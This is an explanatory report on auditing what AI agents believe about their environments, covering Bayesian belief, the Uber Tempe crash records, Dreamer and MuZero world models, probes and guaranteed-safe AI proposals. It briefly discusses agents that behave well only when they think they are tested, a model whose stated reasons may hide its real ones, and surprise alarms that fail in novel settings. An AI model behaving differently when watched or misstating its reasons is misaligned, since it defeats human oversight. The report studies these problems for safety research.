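# Auditing what an AI agent believes about its environment

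## What it means to audit beliefs and why anyone would

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over many steps, such as a language model that logs into servers and runs commands, or a program that steers a robot arm. Auditing an agent's beliefs means finding out what the agent takes to be true about its environment and comparing that with the facts. Most oversight of AI judges what the agent did, whereas a belief audit examines what the agent believed when it acted, for instance whether an agent that deleted a database believed the database was a disposable copy.

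Researchers can investigate an agent's beliefs by inspecting a world model that engineers built as a separate part, reconstructing one from the agent's behaviour, decoding the numbers inside a neural network, translating those numbers into sentences, or asking the agent. Each method produces a *readout*, an estimate of the belief, which an auditor can compare with the *ground truth*, the actual state of the environment.

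### Agents, states and world models

The environment's *state* at any moment is the set of facts that affect what happens next. On a computer network, these might include which machines are running, which passwords work and whether any real people use it. The agent rarely sees the whole state. It receives an observation, such as the output of a command, and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action, written p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) introduces this framework, which is standard in control theory and reinforcement learning.

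An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its goal and its observations so far into an action. In most current agents, the policy is a trained neural network, and the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input are its *activations*. Anyone who runs the network on their own machines can record all of its activations, but working out what they represent is hard.

"World model" is a looser term with two senses, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes as understanding and predicting. A world model can be a representation of the present state, such as where things are and which door is locked. It can also be a transition model inside the agent, which predicts what comes next. A system can do one well and the other badly. The paper notes that a video generator can produce realistic futures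 and still be a poor guide to action, because it loses track of facts that are out of view. The difference also matters to an auditor. An agent that takes a locked door for an open one has misread the present state, while an agent that knows the door is locked but expects to walk through it has a faulty transition model.

### Belief as a probability

In this report, a belief is what the agent takes to be true about its environment, treated as a probability distribution over possible states. The term does not imply consciousness. Zhu defines a belief as the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. An ideal agent updates its belief in two steps. It first uses the transition model to estimate what state its last action probably left the environment in, then applies Bayes' rule to reweight each possible state by how well that state would explain the newest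 observation.

Suppose an agent is on a computer network that may be real or may be a mock-up for testing. The network stays one or the other throughout, so the agent only has to reweight the two possibilities as it finds evidence. It starts with a 10% probability that the network is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then finds years of untidy log files, which are four times as likely on a real network as on a mock-up, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four. A second, independent sign of the same strength multiplies them by four again.

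| | Odds, real to mock-up | Probability that the network is real |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| After one sign | 4 : 9 | about 31% |
| After two signs | 16 : 9 | 64% |

Two mediocre clues have taken the agent from "almost certainly a test" to "probably real". An agent that started at 1% would have reached only about 14% on the same evidence, so two agents can read the clues equally well and still disagree. The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent. If whoever built the mock-up copied the log files and the second clue from the same old server, the second clue adds little, and the agent would be wrong to multiply by four again.

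Treating beliefs as probabilities gives an auditor something definite to estimate and a standard for measuring how far off the agent is, even though trained networks may do nothing like this arithmetic internally.

### Why actions do not settle the matter

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces bad actions to a false belief about the state, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to turn sound beliefs and preferences into the matching action. Any of these could explain the deleted database, and the log of commands would look the same, but the remedies have little in common. If the agent mistook the live database for a copy, a clearer label or a status check would probably have prevented the deletion. If it knew the database was live but gave no weight to the customers' data, a label would not help, and the agent needs different training.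 If it knew the database was live, had every reason to hold back and deleted it anyway, neither remedy fits, because the agent failed to act on what it knew. Language models do fail in this last way. In three cases the paper describes, a model moving through a grid of text correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

A long record of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what it believes, even if the agent reasons perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works in its training population. Treatment A succeeds for 40% of those patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The paper gives two world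 models that agree on every observation from training but disagree about these patients. In one model, A would succeed for 20% of them and B for 80%; in the other, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. An overseer who had watched every prescription and outcome could not tell which model the AI had learned, and so could not predict which treatment it would choose.

The example makes the overseer's job easier by assuming that the AI always picks what it expects to work best and that its expectations were exactly right in training. Under the same assumptions, Bellot and colleagues also prove that an overseer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its decisions as fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have fared equally well.

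### What a belief audit is for

Diagnosis is the most obvious use: an engineer who knows which of the three faults caused a failure knows what to repair.

Prediction is probably the more valuable use of a belief audit. Bellot and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of mind, in which a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can guess what it will do as the climate warms. For AI agents, prediction matters most in situations that nobody can test in advance, because they are rare or because the test itself would be dangerous. An auditor who could tell which of the two world models the medical AI held would know what it was about to prescribe.

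Knowing an agent's beliefs also helps auditors interpret tests. Suppose an agent behaves impeccably for an hour in a mock-up of a company network. If it thought the network had only a 10% chance of being real, that hour is mostly evidence about how it behaves when it thinks examiners are watching. A model's representation or statement that it is in a test, and not in real use, is called *evaluation awareness*. Agents can also mistake real use for a test, and in 2026 auditors had to ask whether agents that did harm had taken their surroundings for a simulation. Deception raises a similar problem. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. An employer cannot tell whether those reasons influenced the recommendations without some access to what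 the model internally relies on.

The last and most ambitious use is to learn things that a capable agent may know and its overseers do not. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an auditor needs questions with settled answers to validate a method, but the questions people most want to ask a powerful model, such as whether string theory is right, have none. The auditor has to validate the method on easy questions and hope that it also works on the others.

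### The strongest case for reading world models

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, makes one of the strongest claims for this approach in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Ruthenis argues that tools for reading and editing the world model of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough to align it robustly, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People care about abstract things such as other people's welfare, but training signals mostly measure shallow proxies. If designers could read the world model, they could find the abstract thing itself and make it the AI's goal. They might even discard the rest of the agent and train a new policy on top of the world model they had understood.

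That would be pointless if world models were unreadable, and most of the essay argues that we should expect them to be readable. Ruthenis first cites the Gooder Regulator Theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a system that acts optimally on a compressed summary of its training data must keep in that summary everything that bears on its choices. A self-driving car can forget about aircraft overhead, for example, but not about rain clouds. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that it is in a format anyone can read.

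Ruthenis argues that an agent's world model needs a stable format because many parts of the agent, including its planner and its various heuristics, have to look things up in it, much as programs need a common format to exchange data. Nobody can say in advance which fact will matter for which goal, so the knowledge can't be kept in separate models for separate tasks. An AI that plays chess and also debates people could keep two models if the tasks never overlapped. Once an opponent starts arguing during the game, however, the moves are evidence of the opponent's state of mind and the argument affects the moves, so the two bodies of knowledge have to connect. An auditor who worked out the common format could read the whole model "in one fell swoop". Ruthenis sees no such pressure on the heuristics' internals, which could be entirely idiosyncratic.

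A common format would be little help if the concepts written in it were alien to humans. Here Ruthenis relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It claims that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is a tiny summary of the whole, that these summaries are the concepts humans use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. An AI that models gearboxes should therefore learn a concept like "the angle of the gear", and a human should recognise it. Wentworth called this an empirical claim and said that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

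### How well the case has held up

The theory has since become more precise and narrower. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers the worrying possibility that two agents make identical predictions using different internal concepts. It proves that one agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other's exactly when two conditions hold: separate parts of the world are independent of each other once the concept is known, and each part alone is enough to determine the concept. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. It can be determined from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, distant chunks carry no further information about each other. Many concepts that an overseer cares about may not meet them. Some readers who commented on Ruthenis's essay expected to find chairs and trees in a world model but doubted that anyone would find "human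 values" there.

Experiments on whether networks converge have given mixed results. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models on top of different vision networks in five simulated environments. The internal representations of the models that used transformers, the architecture behind most current AI, grew more alike during training. Those of the model that used a ResNet, an older design, did not. That model also planned worst in four of the five environments, so someone who believes in convergence could argue that it never became good enough to converge.

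The measurements are less reliable than they look. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that the usual similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Correcting for this removes most of the apparent overall convergence and leaves agreement about which items are close neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on one such measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. A good part of the resemblance evidently comes from shared architecture rather than from learning about the same world.

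Ruthenis raises the most direct counter-evidence in the essay itself. It comes from ROME, a technique that rewrites a single fact in a language model's weights. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model talks about the tower as if it stood there, but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Likewise, an edit to a fact about cheese doesn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. If the model kept its facts in one connected store, such changes should spread. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have so far missed the unified world model, or that it forms only in more capable systems, but allows that there may be no pressure to form one at all. No failure in a present-day model can count against the idea that a unified world model forms only in more capable systems.

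Newer surgical edits still have this problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests of AlphaEdit, a later method, on 100 edits. It scored 0.21 on whether logical consequences of the edit followed, and 0.48 and 0.00 on two tests of combining the edited fact with others. A blunter method does much better. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The model then used that temperature in code for a smart oven, and the temperature influenced its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. Claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, stayed brittle. The success of this training makes failed edits weaker evidence that knowledge is scattered, since the editing method may be at fault. But it doesn't show that there is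 a single store, because training on that many documents could write the same fact in many places.

### The case for watching actions instead

Harm comes from actions, which an overseer can observe directly. A company can log every command its agent runs and block the dangerous ones without knowing what the agent believes. A readout of the agent's beliefs is an inference, and it can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Earlier researchers had trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell whether a language model held a sentence to be true, and the probes did well. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original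 sentences, so an overseer who trusted them would have been worse off than one with no probe at all.

This objection is strong when someone can stop a harmful action in time or undo it afterwards. It is weaker when the action is irreversible, or when the agent is about to face conditions unlike any on record, as the medical AI was. The objection is a good reason to monitor actions first and to use a belief audit only for information that the action log can't provide.

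### Four questions for any audit

A network may have no belief to read, because it can produce correct answers from a patchwork of heuristics without representing the fact in question. Herrmann and Levinstein propose signs that a belief is present. A decoded belief should stay the same when the sentence is rephrased, high confidence in a claim should come with low confidence in its denial, and the same decoding method should work for claims about the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

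A good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that the readout is accurate, as the negated sentences showed. The test set has to include cases where any coincidences the method might rely on no longer hold.

Auditors can't verify a readout of an agent's belief just by comparing it with the actual state of the environment. If the two disagree, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly reported a false belief, which is what audits are meant to find. Auditors need further evidence to tell these apart, such as what the agent had seen up to that point.

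Information can be decodable from an agent's network even when the agent's choice of action depends on something else. To test whether a belief drives action, researchers use a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations that seem to encode the fact and check whether the agent then behaves as though the fact had changed.

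## Systems built with a separate world model

An agent's beliefs are easiest to audit when its designers made the world model a distinct part, with its own inputs, outputs and training, because the auditor then knows where to look. The beliefs an auditor can read there depend on what the designers built the model to predict. Some driving software logs its beliefs in words such as "bicycle", while some game-playing programs have a model that predicts little beyond how well they will score.

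### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept a list of the objects around it, with a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and a predicted path for each. The list was a world model in both senses, since it represented the present and predicted what would come next. Because engineers had chosen the categories, investigators could read the records without decoding them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded about Herzberg.

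| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
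| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash, but it never classed her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, and without them it could not detect that she was moving. By default, it treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. As a result, it recorded Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling alongside the car.

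Uber's software correctly placed the woman in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car still did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The software therefore held a false belief for more than four seconds, then failed to act on a true one. Uber had to fix these two faults separately. The revised software keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, and it brakes even when braking can only soften the impact.

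Speed and brake data alone would not have revealed the first fault and could have misled investigators about what the software had detected. According to the NTSB, the car slowed slightly between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact because it was approaching a planned right turn at the next junction, but the slowdown could have been mistaken for a weak response to detecting her.

The record of beliefs explains the software's failure but not the whole crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's poor management of safety among the contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

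### How a Dreamer agent forms a belief

Uber's list of categories did not include jaywalkers. A learned world model needs no such list, but it stores what it has learned as unlabelled numbers. Dreamer is the best-known family of agents with learned world models. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced its third version, DreamerV3, which handled over 150 tasks with a single configuration.

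*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the DreamerV3 equations. At each time step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, such as a camera image, and the world model does four things:

1. It updates a memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), from the previous memory, the previous description of the scene and the last action.
2. It predicts the new scene from memory alone, before using the image. This prediction is the *prior*, p(zₜ | hₜ), a probability distribution over possible descriptions z.
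3. An encoder combines the memory with the image to produce the *posterior*, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), a corrected distribution over the same descriptions.
4. Further small networks, or *heads*, take hₜ and a description drawn from the posterior and predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. The head that produces the image is the *decoder*.

The prior and posterior correspond to the prediction and correction steps of an ideal belief update. The correspondence is loose because the encoder is a trained network, which is not guaranteed to combine evidence according to Bayes' rule.

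Training adjusts all these networks together. One part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, penalises wrong predictions of the image, reward and end of the episode. Another part penalises the gap between posterior and prior, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

Suppose z records only whether a door is open, and the prior gives a 10% chance that it is. If the image raises the posterior probability to 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the image lowers it to 1%, the divergence is about 0.07 nats. So the KL term, which is used as a training signal, also measures how surprising the image was.

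The divergence term trains the prior to predict the encoder's output, but it also pushes the encoder towards outputs that are easy to predict. DreamerV3 gives the second effect less weight and switches the whole term off when the divergence is below one nat. Training still puts some pressure on the encoder to leave out whatever is hard to predict, so an auditor should not assume that the posterior contains everything in the image.

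The model generates an imagined future without using the encoder. It draws a description from the prior, feeds it back in with a chosen action, and repeats. Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined rollouts, but when the agent is running, the policy picks each action directly from the current memory and description, without generating a rollout first. A decoded rollout therefore shows what the agent's transition model predicts and the kind of future that trained the policy, not a plan the agent used to choose its actions.

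### What an auditor can do with the parts

An auditor can use the decoder to turn the agent's posterior into a picture that estimates what the agent takes the present scene to be, and to turn a rollout into pictures of what the transition model predicts. If the agent walks into a locked door, the auditor can use these pictures to tell whether it misread the present scene or has a faulty transition model. The auditor can also feed the transition model actions that the agent did not take and see what it predicts.

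A single rollout shows only one of the futures that the agent considers possible. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a distribution over states but follows just one sample from it each time. If the agent's belief is split 70 to 30 between an open and a closed door, a single rollout will show one or the other and look equally definite either way. To estimate the split, an auditor has to draw many samples and count how often each state appears.

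Realistic pictures from a world model aren't strong evidence that the model is accurate. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and Yan, 2026) compared world models for driving and found that those with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics. Auditors may also have no pictures to inspect. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes Dreamer-CDP, a variant of Dreamer that learns without reconstructing images, because reconstruction can make a model focus on vivid details that don't matter to the task. This might make a better agent, but it removes the auditor's most convenient readout of the model.

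An auditor can use the reward head to see which states the agent has learned to associate with reward. Running it on imagined scenes could reveal that the agent predicts a high reward for knocking something over on the way to its goal, before the agent reaches such a scene. Auditors can also train their own Dreamer-style model to look for failures without running every episode in the real environment. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts the architecture to start from a proposed set-up of the environment, imitate a trained agent's actions and predict whether the agent would fail. This model contains the auditors' estimate of the agent and its surroundings, so it doesn't show what the agent itself believes.

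### Dreamer 4

The newest version of Dreamer abandons much of this design. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft gameplay. It learned entirely from recordings and experience simulated by its world model, without interacting with the game until its evaluation.

Dreamer 4 still has an encoder and a decoder, which turn video frames into compact sets of numbers and back. A transformer predicts the numbers for the next frame from earlier frames and actions, starting with random noise and refining it in four passes. The model has no recurrent memory. It also has no separate prior and posterior, so an auditor can't use the KL divergence between them to measure surprise, and has to generate frames and compare them with what really happened instead.

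The transformer can process the last 9.6 seconds of play, about six times as much as earlier Minecraft models could. This window still limits what the agent can believe about things it can no longer see. If the agent turns away from a chest for more than 9.6 seconds, nothing in the transformer's input shows that the chest exists.

Two of the design choices help keep the agent's goals out of its predictions. The parts of the transformer that predict frames receive no information from the parts that represent the current task, so changing the task cannot directly change the forecast. Hafner and colleagues also trained the forecasts on an even sample of the recordings. Using only the successful clips they had selected to teach the agent its tasks would have made the forecasts too optimistic, because a model trained mostly on successes may predict success whatever the agent does. An auditor would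 want to know, for any world model, whether task information can reach the predictions and how the training data was sampled.

In the most direct test of the model, a person played inside it. The player got a starting image and a task, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and the model generated every following frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of the 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate whole structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 also had faults, such as inventory items that blurred or changed over time. This kind of test suits audits because the auditor can go straight to the situations that matter and try unusual actions. But a person has to judge each attempt, and 16 tasks cover very little of Minecraft.

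A world model that a person can play in does not guarantee a capable agent. In 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real Minecraft game, the Dreamer 4 agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found a diamond.

The model needed little data about actions. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on all the video but gave it the matching mouse and keyboard records for only 100 hours. On one measure of image quality, this version achieved 85% of the improvement that the full records brought. Another version had action records only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but it predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the game's two other realms, where its training video had no such records. This generalisation is impressive, but a prediction in those realms is based on much less evidence than one in the ordinary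 landscape, and the generated frames do not show this difference.

### Surprise is an unreliable alarm

Surprise seems like a natural way to detect when an agent's world model no longer fits the world. When the agent observes something different from what the model predicted, the KL divergence should jump. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a first-person maze. They trained DreamerV3 on a map with a sealed room, then opened a door to that room and followed the same routes through the old and new maps.

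Each warning signal's score is how often it was higher for a frame of the new room than for a familiar frame, so a useless signal would score 0.5. KL surprise scored 0.24, meaning it was usually lower in the room the agent had never seen. Disagreement among several separately trained models scored 0.21, and the error in the reconstructed image scored only 0.06. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the model made sharp predictions about it. These signals measure how accurate or how confident the prediction was, and neither depends on how much relevant experience the model has had.

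Wen and colleagues changed the model so that it keeps track of experience separately. DreamerV3 always mixes 1% of pure guesswork into its prior, so that it never rules anything out completely. In their version, LucidWM, the share of guesswork depends on the evidence behind each prediction:

u = W / (W + S)

Here u is the model's doubt, S is the amount of evidence and W is a constant, equal to 2 in the paper's example. The ordinary model's fixed 1% doubt corresponds to 198 units of evidence for every prediction, even about things it has never encountered. LucidWM's training pushes S towards zero wherever experience doesn't support a higher value. With only 2 units of evidence, doubt rises to 50%.

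Doubt scored 0.77 in the maze and between 0.82 and 0.96 on three other world models. In a test with a simulated walking robot, it raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the usual measure, the spread of the predictions, missed all of them. An auditor can't simply add this measure to an existing agent, because the evidence totals are meaningless unless training has tied them to experience. The same formula applied to ordinary DreamerV3 scored 0.24.

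High doubt doesn't show that a belief is false, either. When Wen and colleagues repainted the walls of a dead end without moving them, the agent's doubt rose sharply, although its belief about the layout was still correct. They had programmed the agent to turn back when doubt stayed high, so it left the dead end and reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. If the repainted corridor had been the only way to the goal, the same rule would have hindered the agent.

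### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), also uses a separate world model to look ahead before every move. But it has no decoder, and no training signal requires its model to resemble the world.

The agent first turns its observations into a set of numbers, s⁰. For each action it considers, the model produces the next set of numbers and a predicted reward. From any set of numbers it also predicts a *value*, the total reward it expects from there on, and a policy, its first guess at good moves. Training compares the predicted rewards with the rewards the agent actually received, the value with an improved estimate, and the policy with the moves that the agent's search favoured. The intermediate numbers can be anything that makes those predictions accurate.

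The theory behind such models is *value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Take a state s, a policy π and any function v that assigns a value to states. The expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is

E[r + γ v(s′)]

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same answer to this calculation as the environment does, for every policy and value function in a chosen set.

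Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for dropping off a parcel but breaks a vase in the process. Its reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the next state has the same value, say 5, whether or not the vase breaks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 in both cases. A model that predicts an intact vase is therefore just as value equivalent as one that correctly predicts a broken one, and so is a model that leaves vases out altogether.

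A value-equivalent model can leave out damage that the reward ignores, though it need not. This is a problem for an auditor, because such damage is one of the main things an audit should catch. Adding more policies and value functions to the set that defines equivalence rules out more models. If some value function in the set distinguishes whole vases from broken ones, the model must too.

MuZero does not fully achieve even value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each model's predicted reward for a sequence of actions with the actual reward. When the actions followed the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the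 limit of 10 steps on the control tasks and 5 in Breakout.

They next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model's prediction tended to be, because the model had learned mostly from what the agent actually did. So the model's predictions deserve the least trust when an auditor uses them to find out what a MuZero agent expected to happen if it had done something quite different.

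The planning tests show how MuZero manages despite its model's errors. Its search normally starts from its first guess at good moves. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, searching with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than an unguided search using the true rules. With the guidance restored, planning helped in the two control tasks, but in Breakout it never beat following the first guess. In the pole task, they also found that the guidance kept the search among sequences where the model's errors were smaller. To focus the test on the model, they replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play to the end of each search, so the complete agent would do better than these results suggest.

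The world model would make plenty of wrong predictions, but many would be about actions the agent was never going to take. An auditor who examined only the world model might therefore overestimate how confused the agent was.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added image reconstruction to MuZero's training to try to make its internal states visible, and studied the results in two board games and three Atari games. The model became less accurate the further ahead it simulated, but the agent still played well because planning corrected many of the errors. Their method makes a MuZero-like agent easier to inspect. However, training a model to reconstruct the board rewards it for representing the board, so the pictures are only indirect evidence of what an ordinary MuZero represents.

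### Accurate models and successful agents

Lambert and colleagues named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Designers train a world model to predict well, but they want an agent that acts well, and improving one doesn't reliably improve the other. For example, a model can lower its average prediction error by predicting the background exactly while losing track of a small ball that the game depends on.

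The clearest recent measurements come from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). They tested DreamerV3 and two other designs, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated machines whose true state was always known. They gave each world model a starting point and a list of actions, let it predict ahead without further observations, and compared its predictions with its own encoder's output from the real images. A perfect match scores 100%.

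Some of their results for swinging up a pole on a cart show accuracy and success coming apart in both directions:

| World model | Input | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Exact state | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | Exact state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image, plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | Exact state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | Three images, plus velocities | 96.3% | 178 |

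TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward even when its predictions were nearly worthless after 30 steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may compensate for the model's errors, or that training on a single task allows shortcuts. LeWM has no trained policy, so it must plan with its model, and 30 accurate steps were too few to plan the whole swing.

Much of the trouble came from motion. The researchers could recover positions from the models' internal numbers quite accurately, but velocities less accurately, especially in models trained on images. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved predictions by TD-MPC2 and LeWM but did not help DreamerV3.

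They also showed that an auditor can check the present state thoroughly and still miss a broken transition model. They gave a planner a perfect description of the cart and pole and added noise only to its predictions of what would happen next. The planner's reward fell, but every test of whether the present state could be recovered still gave a perfect score. The systems in all these experiments are small and simple, so the results show only that success and accuracy can diverge, not how often they do in larger agents.

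Good performance is no evidence that an agent's beliefs are true, and false beliefs in its world model don't always predict bad behaviour. It matters a great deal to auditors whether the agent consults the model when it acts, as MuZero does, or used it only during training, as Dreamer did.

### Tools for opening world models

Researchers have good software for examining the internals of language models, but most of it cannot represent actions, time steps or imagined futures. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit intended to fill this gap. A developer writes a small adapter that lets the toolkit set up a model's starting state, encode an observation, advance the state and draw a sample. The same analyses then work on any model with an adapter.

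The toolkit can record a model's activations at every time step, start an imagined rollout from any of them, and train probes on the recordings. It can also run causal interventions by replaying a recorded episode with one activation overwritten and measuring how the model's predicted future changes.

The toolkit has adapters for nine models, including the first three versions of Dreamer but not Dreamer 4 or MuZero. It slowed a model by about 12% when attached but idle, which would be tolerable for constant monitoring. Recording everything made the model nearly seven times slower. The software is still at an early stage, and the only full demonstration used I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions. The toolkit's built-in measure of surprise is the same KL divergence that failed in the maze.

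*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* provides evidence that such interventions work on world models for games. It examined two models trained on Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could recover the positions of objects and the score from both models' activations, and shifting the activations in the direction a probe had found changed the models' predictions to match. The models therefore used this information, at least to predict the next frame. These results don't show whether an agent trained on those predictions would also act differently.

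### Making the world model the basis of oversight

Some researchers want to build a separate world model for overseers, rather than only inspect whatever model an agent happens to have. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or at least to put a quantified bound on the risk that it doesn't. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

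This would avoid many of the difficulties with MuZero and Dreamer. The overseers' model would be designed so that humans could inspect it, and it could include the vase even if the agent's own model left it out. The agent's beliefs could stay opaque, because the proof is about the effects of the agent's outputs.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about which theory is right. The system could act as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. In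 June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

The main objection to both proposals is that they move the hard part of the problem into the world model. A proof holds only in the world the model describes. The assumptions in Uber's software left out people who cross away from a crosswalk, and a verifier working from the same assumptions could have certified that the car would never hit them. Roads are also simple compared with the settings where people most want guarantees, which involve the behaviour of other people and institutions.

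Supporters can reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can allow for a wide range of outcomes where knowledge is poor, so that the verifier approves fewer actions. Overseers can begin with narrow systems whose physics is well understood. They can also keep comparing the model's predictions with reality and switch to a simple, safe fallback when the two diverge.

The first two parts of this reply are sound, though a model so cautious that it allows for almost any outcome will rule out almost every action. The third part needs an alarm that works in unfamiliar conditions. In the maze, the standard alarms gave their lowest readings in the one room the agent had never seen. In Tempe, a human operator was there to take over, but the software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

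## Reconstructing a world model from behaviour alone

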